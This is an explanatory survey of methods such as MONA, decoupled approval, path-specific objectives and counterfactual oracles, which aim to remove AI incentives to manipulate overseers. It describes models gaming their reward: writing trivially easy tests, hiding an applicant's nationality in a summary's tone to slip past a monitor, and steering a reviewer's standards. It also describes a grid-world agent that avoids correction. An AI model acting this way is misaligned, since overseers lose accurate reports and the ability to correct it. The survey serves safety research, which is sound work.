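The approval scores in this experiment came from a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human overseer would have to predict the consequences of an action that nobody carried out, which Uesato and colleagues think may be harder than rating an action that was carried out. Their agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

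### When the persuasion is in the report

Decoupled approval does not stop a persuasive report from earning reward, because the reviewer has to read the report to rate it. Suppose a plain report deserves 6 points and a report with spin deserves 5, but spin raises the reviewer's rating by 2. The reviewer will give the plain report 6 and the one with spin 7, whichever report the AI delivered to the company, so training will favor spin.

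Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing", meaning that they raise the rating specifically for queries about the same action. They acknowledge that such actions break their assumption, but suspect that the method could still work if the policy is unlikely enough to choose them at each step. That might hold for pressing a hidden button, but it is less likely to hold for influence through a report's tone, because every report has one.

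The method does handle some influence on the reviewer's later ratings. If a flattering report puts the reviewer in a generous mood that adds a point to whatever they rate next, the extra point cancels out. But a change in the reviewer's standards seldom affects all reports equally. A reviewer who has come to accept secondary results as good evidence will overrate only the reports that rely on them. The more such reports the policy delivers, the better its next ones will score, even though no report affects its own rating in this way.

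### Planning with the current reward model

An AI that plans ahead can gain by changing the standard that will judge its later work. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having such an AI judge every possible future by its current reward function instead, and Everitt and colleagues later worked out when this removes the incentive. The change is a small one:

Ordinary planning maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
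Planning with the current model maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_now)

Suppose an AI's reports this year could make reviewers accept weaker evidence next year. An ordinary planner would count the higher scores it could then get. A planner that uses the current reward model scores next year's reports by this year's standards, so lowering the standards doesn't raise its score.

How the planner predicts its own behavior also matters. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, a user can correct the mistaken reward for rocks. If the planner takes into account that a correction would change what it does later, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on its current reward model, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles that switch the rewards, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

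The second kind of planner is easier to correct but can waste effort, because it does not prepare for corrections. It might push rocks into the goal area, then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. The result also requires that the reward model affect the world only through the AI's own actions. If a regulator inspected the reward model and approved drugs faster when the model looked strict, the AI would have a reason to make it look strict.

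This method addresses later changes to the reward model, but not persuasion that the current one already rewards. Everitt and colleagues support it with causal diagrams and small worked examples, and leave practical algorithms to later research.

### Holding the overseer's standards fixed in the calculation

Path-specific objectives extend the same idea to anything that the designer does not want the AI to use as a means. Farquhar and colleagues have the designer name the delicate part of the world, such as a person's preferences. Training then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action:

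Score of a = reward if the AI does a, but Z develops as it would under the default action

Z is the delicate part, which in the paper's example is a person's position. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but the person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. A path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay where they are, so pushing them would not raise its calculated score, and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

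The designer has to choose how to estimate what would have happened by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how Z usually changes, or, most simply, freeze Z at its present value, as planning with the current reward model does. Farquhar and colleagues also treat decoupled approval as a special case, in which the default is a fresh draw from the AI's own policy.

In a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, each of the three options slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. None of them stopped the drift. Users in the simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

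The method is harder to apply outside a simulator. When an effect occurs over more than one step, the designer generally cannot tell from experiments alone how much of it passed through the delicate part, and so needs further assumptions about cause and effect.

In the drug-trial example, a designer could treat the reviewer's standards as delicate and hold them fixed when calculating the AI's reward, so that the AI gains nothing by lowering them. Doing the same with the reviewer's beliefs about the current trial would also remove the reward for good evidence, because good evidence earns approval by changing those beliefs. Path-specific objectives can therefore protect the reviewer's standards but not their verdict on the current report.

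### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The method with the most relevant tests on language models is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that some reward hacks need several steps, where an early step prepares the ground for a high reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early step because of the later reward. MONA reinforces each step only for the reward it gets immediately:

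Ordinary training maximizes r(s, a) + expected later rewards
MONA maximizes r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval term is the overseer's prediction, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

Suppose the drug-trial AI first writes an analysis plan and then a report. Ordinary training might reinforce a plan with twenty secondary outcomes, because one of them will probably look favorable and make the report easier to approve. MONA bases the plan's reward only on the reviewer's assessment of the plan, not on whether the report is later approved.

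Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. But they say it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater *think* that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore addresses influence on later verdicts, but not sycophancy or any other persuasion that works in a single step. Letting the AI explain its action before the overseer approves it can make such persuasion more likely. For this reason, the researchers recommend combining MONA with other forms of oversight.

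They tested it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, in two tasks with two steps each:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs scored well on those but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
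- **Summarizing a loan application, then deciding.** The model had to remove the applicant's nationality from the summary and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality did not catch it. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.

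The loan task shows that training can teach a model to influence a later decision through tone alone, but the model made that decision itself, and no person took part.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scored the summary by the copy's decision. The model again learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy detected it. This counts against feedback with hindsight, which the 2025 paper *RLHS* proposed to make raters harder to mislead. A rater who has seen the outcome can better judge whether a step worked, but may reward a plan without understanding why it worked. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think feedback based on foresight will be safer for AI much more capable than people, combined with some other method to deal with persuasion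 in a single step.

MONA prevents the AI from learning good plans that the overseer does not recognize as good. The researchers give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also notes the loss in performance. It reports that methods of limiting optimization had mostly not been tested in frontier systems, with MONA as the exception.

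It is less clear how well MONA works when the approval comes from a learned model. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a grid world from the original paper where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original researchers' released data, ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval never led to the hack and produced the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to recognize good and bad behavior. The best version again produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

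Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence, because an agent that seldom manages to do the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat at it.

### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

All the methods so far still reward the AI for what an overseer thinks of its work. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the reader from the reward altogether. Their *counterfactual oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward:

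Reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does, o is the answer, F is the true value, and S is a scoring rule that an honest estimate maximizes, such as −(F − o)². Persuasion can only work on someone who reads the answer, and answers that are read earn no reward, so the oracle has no incentive to persuade. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer, and no chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward.

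This is the only method described here that stops rewarding influence on the present reader as well as on later ones. It does so by giving up human verdicts, so it works only for questions whose answers a machine can score. The drug company could ask how many patients will drop out of the next trial. It could also ask whether a treatment will work, but only if it was prepared to run the trial whenever an answer went unread. It could not ask whether a report is a fair summary of the evidence, because somebody would have to read the report to judge it.

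Feedback is also scarce. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, 10,000 questions produce only 100 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variant in which answers go unread only inside the oracle's model of the world. This would avoid hiding real answers but would make the oracle depend on the quality of that model.

The oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's errors fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. A prediction can still be useful as a warning even if publishing it makes it wrong. For example, if the oracle predicts that a fifth of the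 patients will drop out, the company can use that prediction to prevent it.

The method can fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which they act on the second one's answer.

### Deciding which influence is acceptable

Designers who use these methods have to decide what to protect. If they freeze the reviewer's standards, they have to choose which version to freeze, and if they use a default, they have to specify what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues argue that such choices are partly moral, because people's standards also change for good reasons and designers cannot use the mathematics to distinguish those changes from manipulation.

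Judging an AI by a person's present standards does not guarantee that it will leave those standards unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. As a side effect, this changes his preferences, and once he is a poet he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still goes by what he wanted at the start.

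They compare eight possible objectives, all of which have flaws. One judges the AI by the standards a person would have developed without it. This avoids locking in the person's present views, but gives up the AI's help in developing better ones. A more cautious objective, which they propose, accepts a policy only if every set of standards the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing.

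The cautious rule would forbid a lot of useful teaching. Suppose the AI could teach the drug-trial reviewer to check how many patients dropped out. This is worth −1 point by the reviewer's old standards, which count it as wasted time, and +5 by the new ones. The rule forbids the AI from teaching it because it scores below doing nothing by one of the two sets of standards. Carroll and colleagues found that doing nothing was the only policy that satisfied the rule in some of their examples, including the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories.

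Path-specific objectives partly address this, because they remove the incentive to change someone's standards without forbidding the change. An honest report can still teach the reviewer about dropouts. The designer does not have to say which standards are best, only that the AI should not be rewarded for changing them. This works well enough when teaching is a by-product, but badly for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, where changing the person is the purpose and training has to reward it somehow.

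It also leaves the designer to decide which changes in the reviewer to keep when collecting new labels. The drug company could have statisticians who have not read the AI's reports examine how the reviewer's standards have changed over a year. They might keep the new habit of checking dropouts and reject the new tolerance for secondary results. That choice would depend on what counts as good evidence, which none of the training methods can determine.
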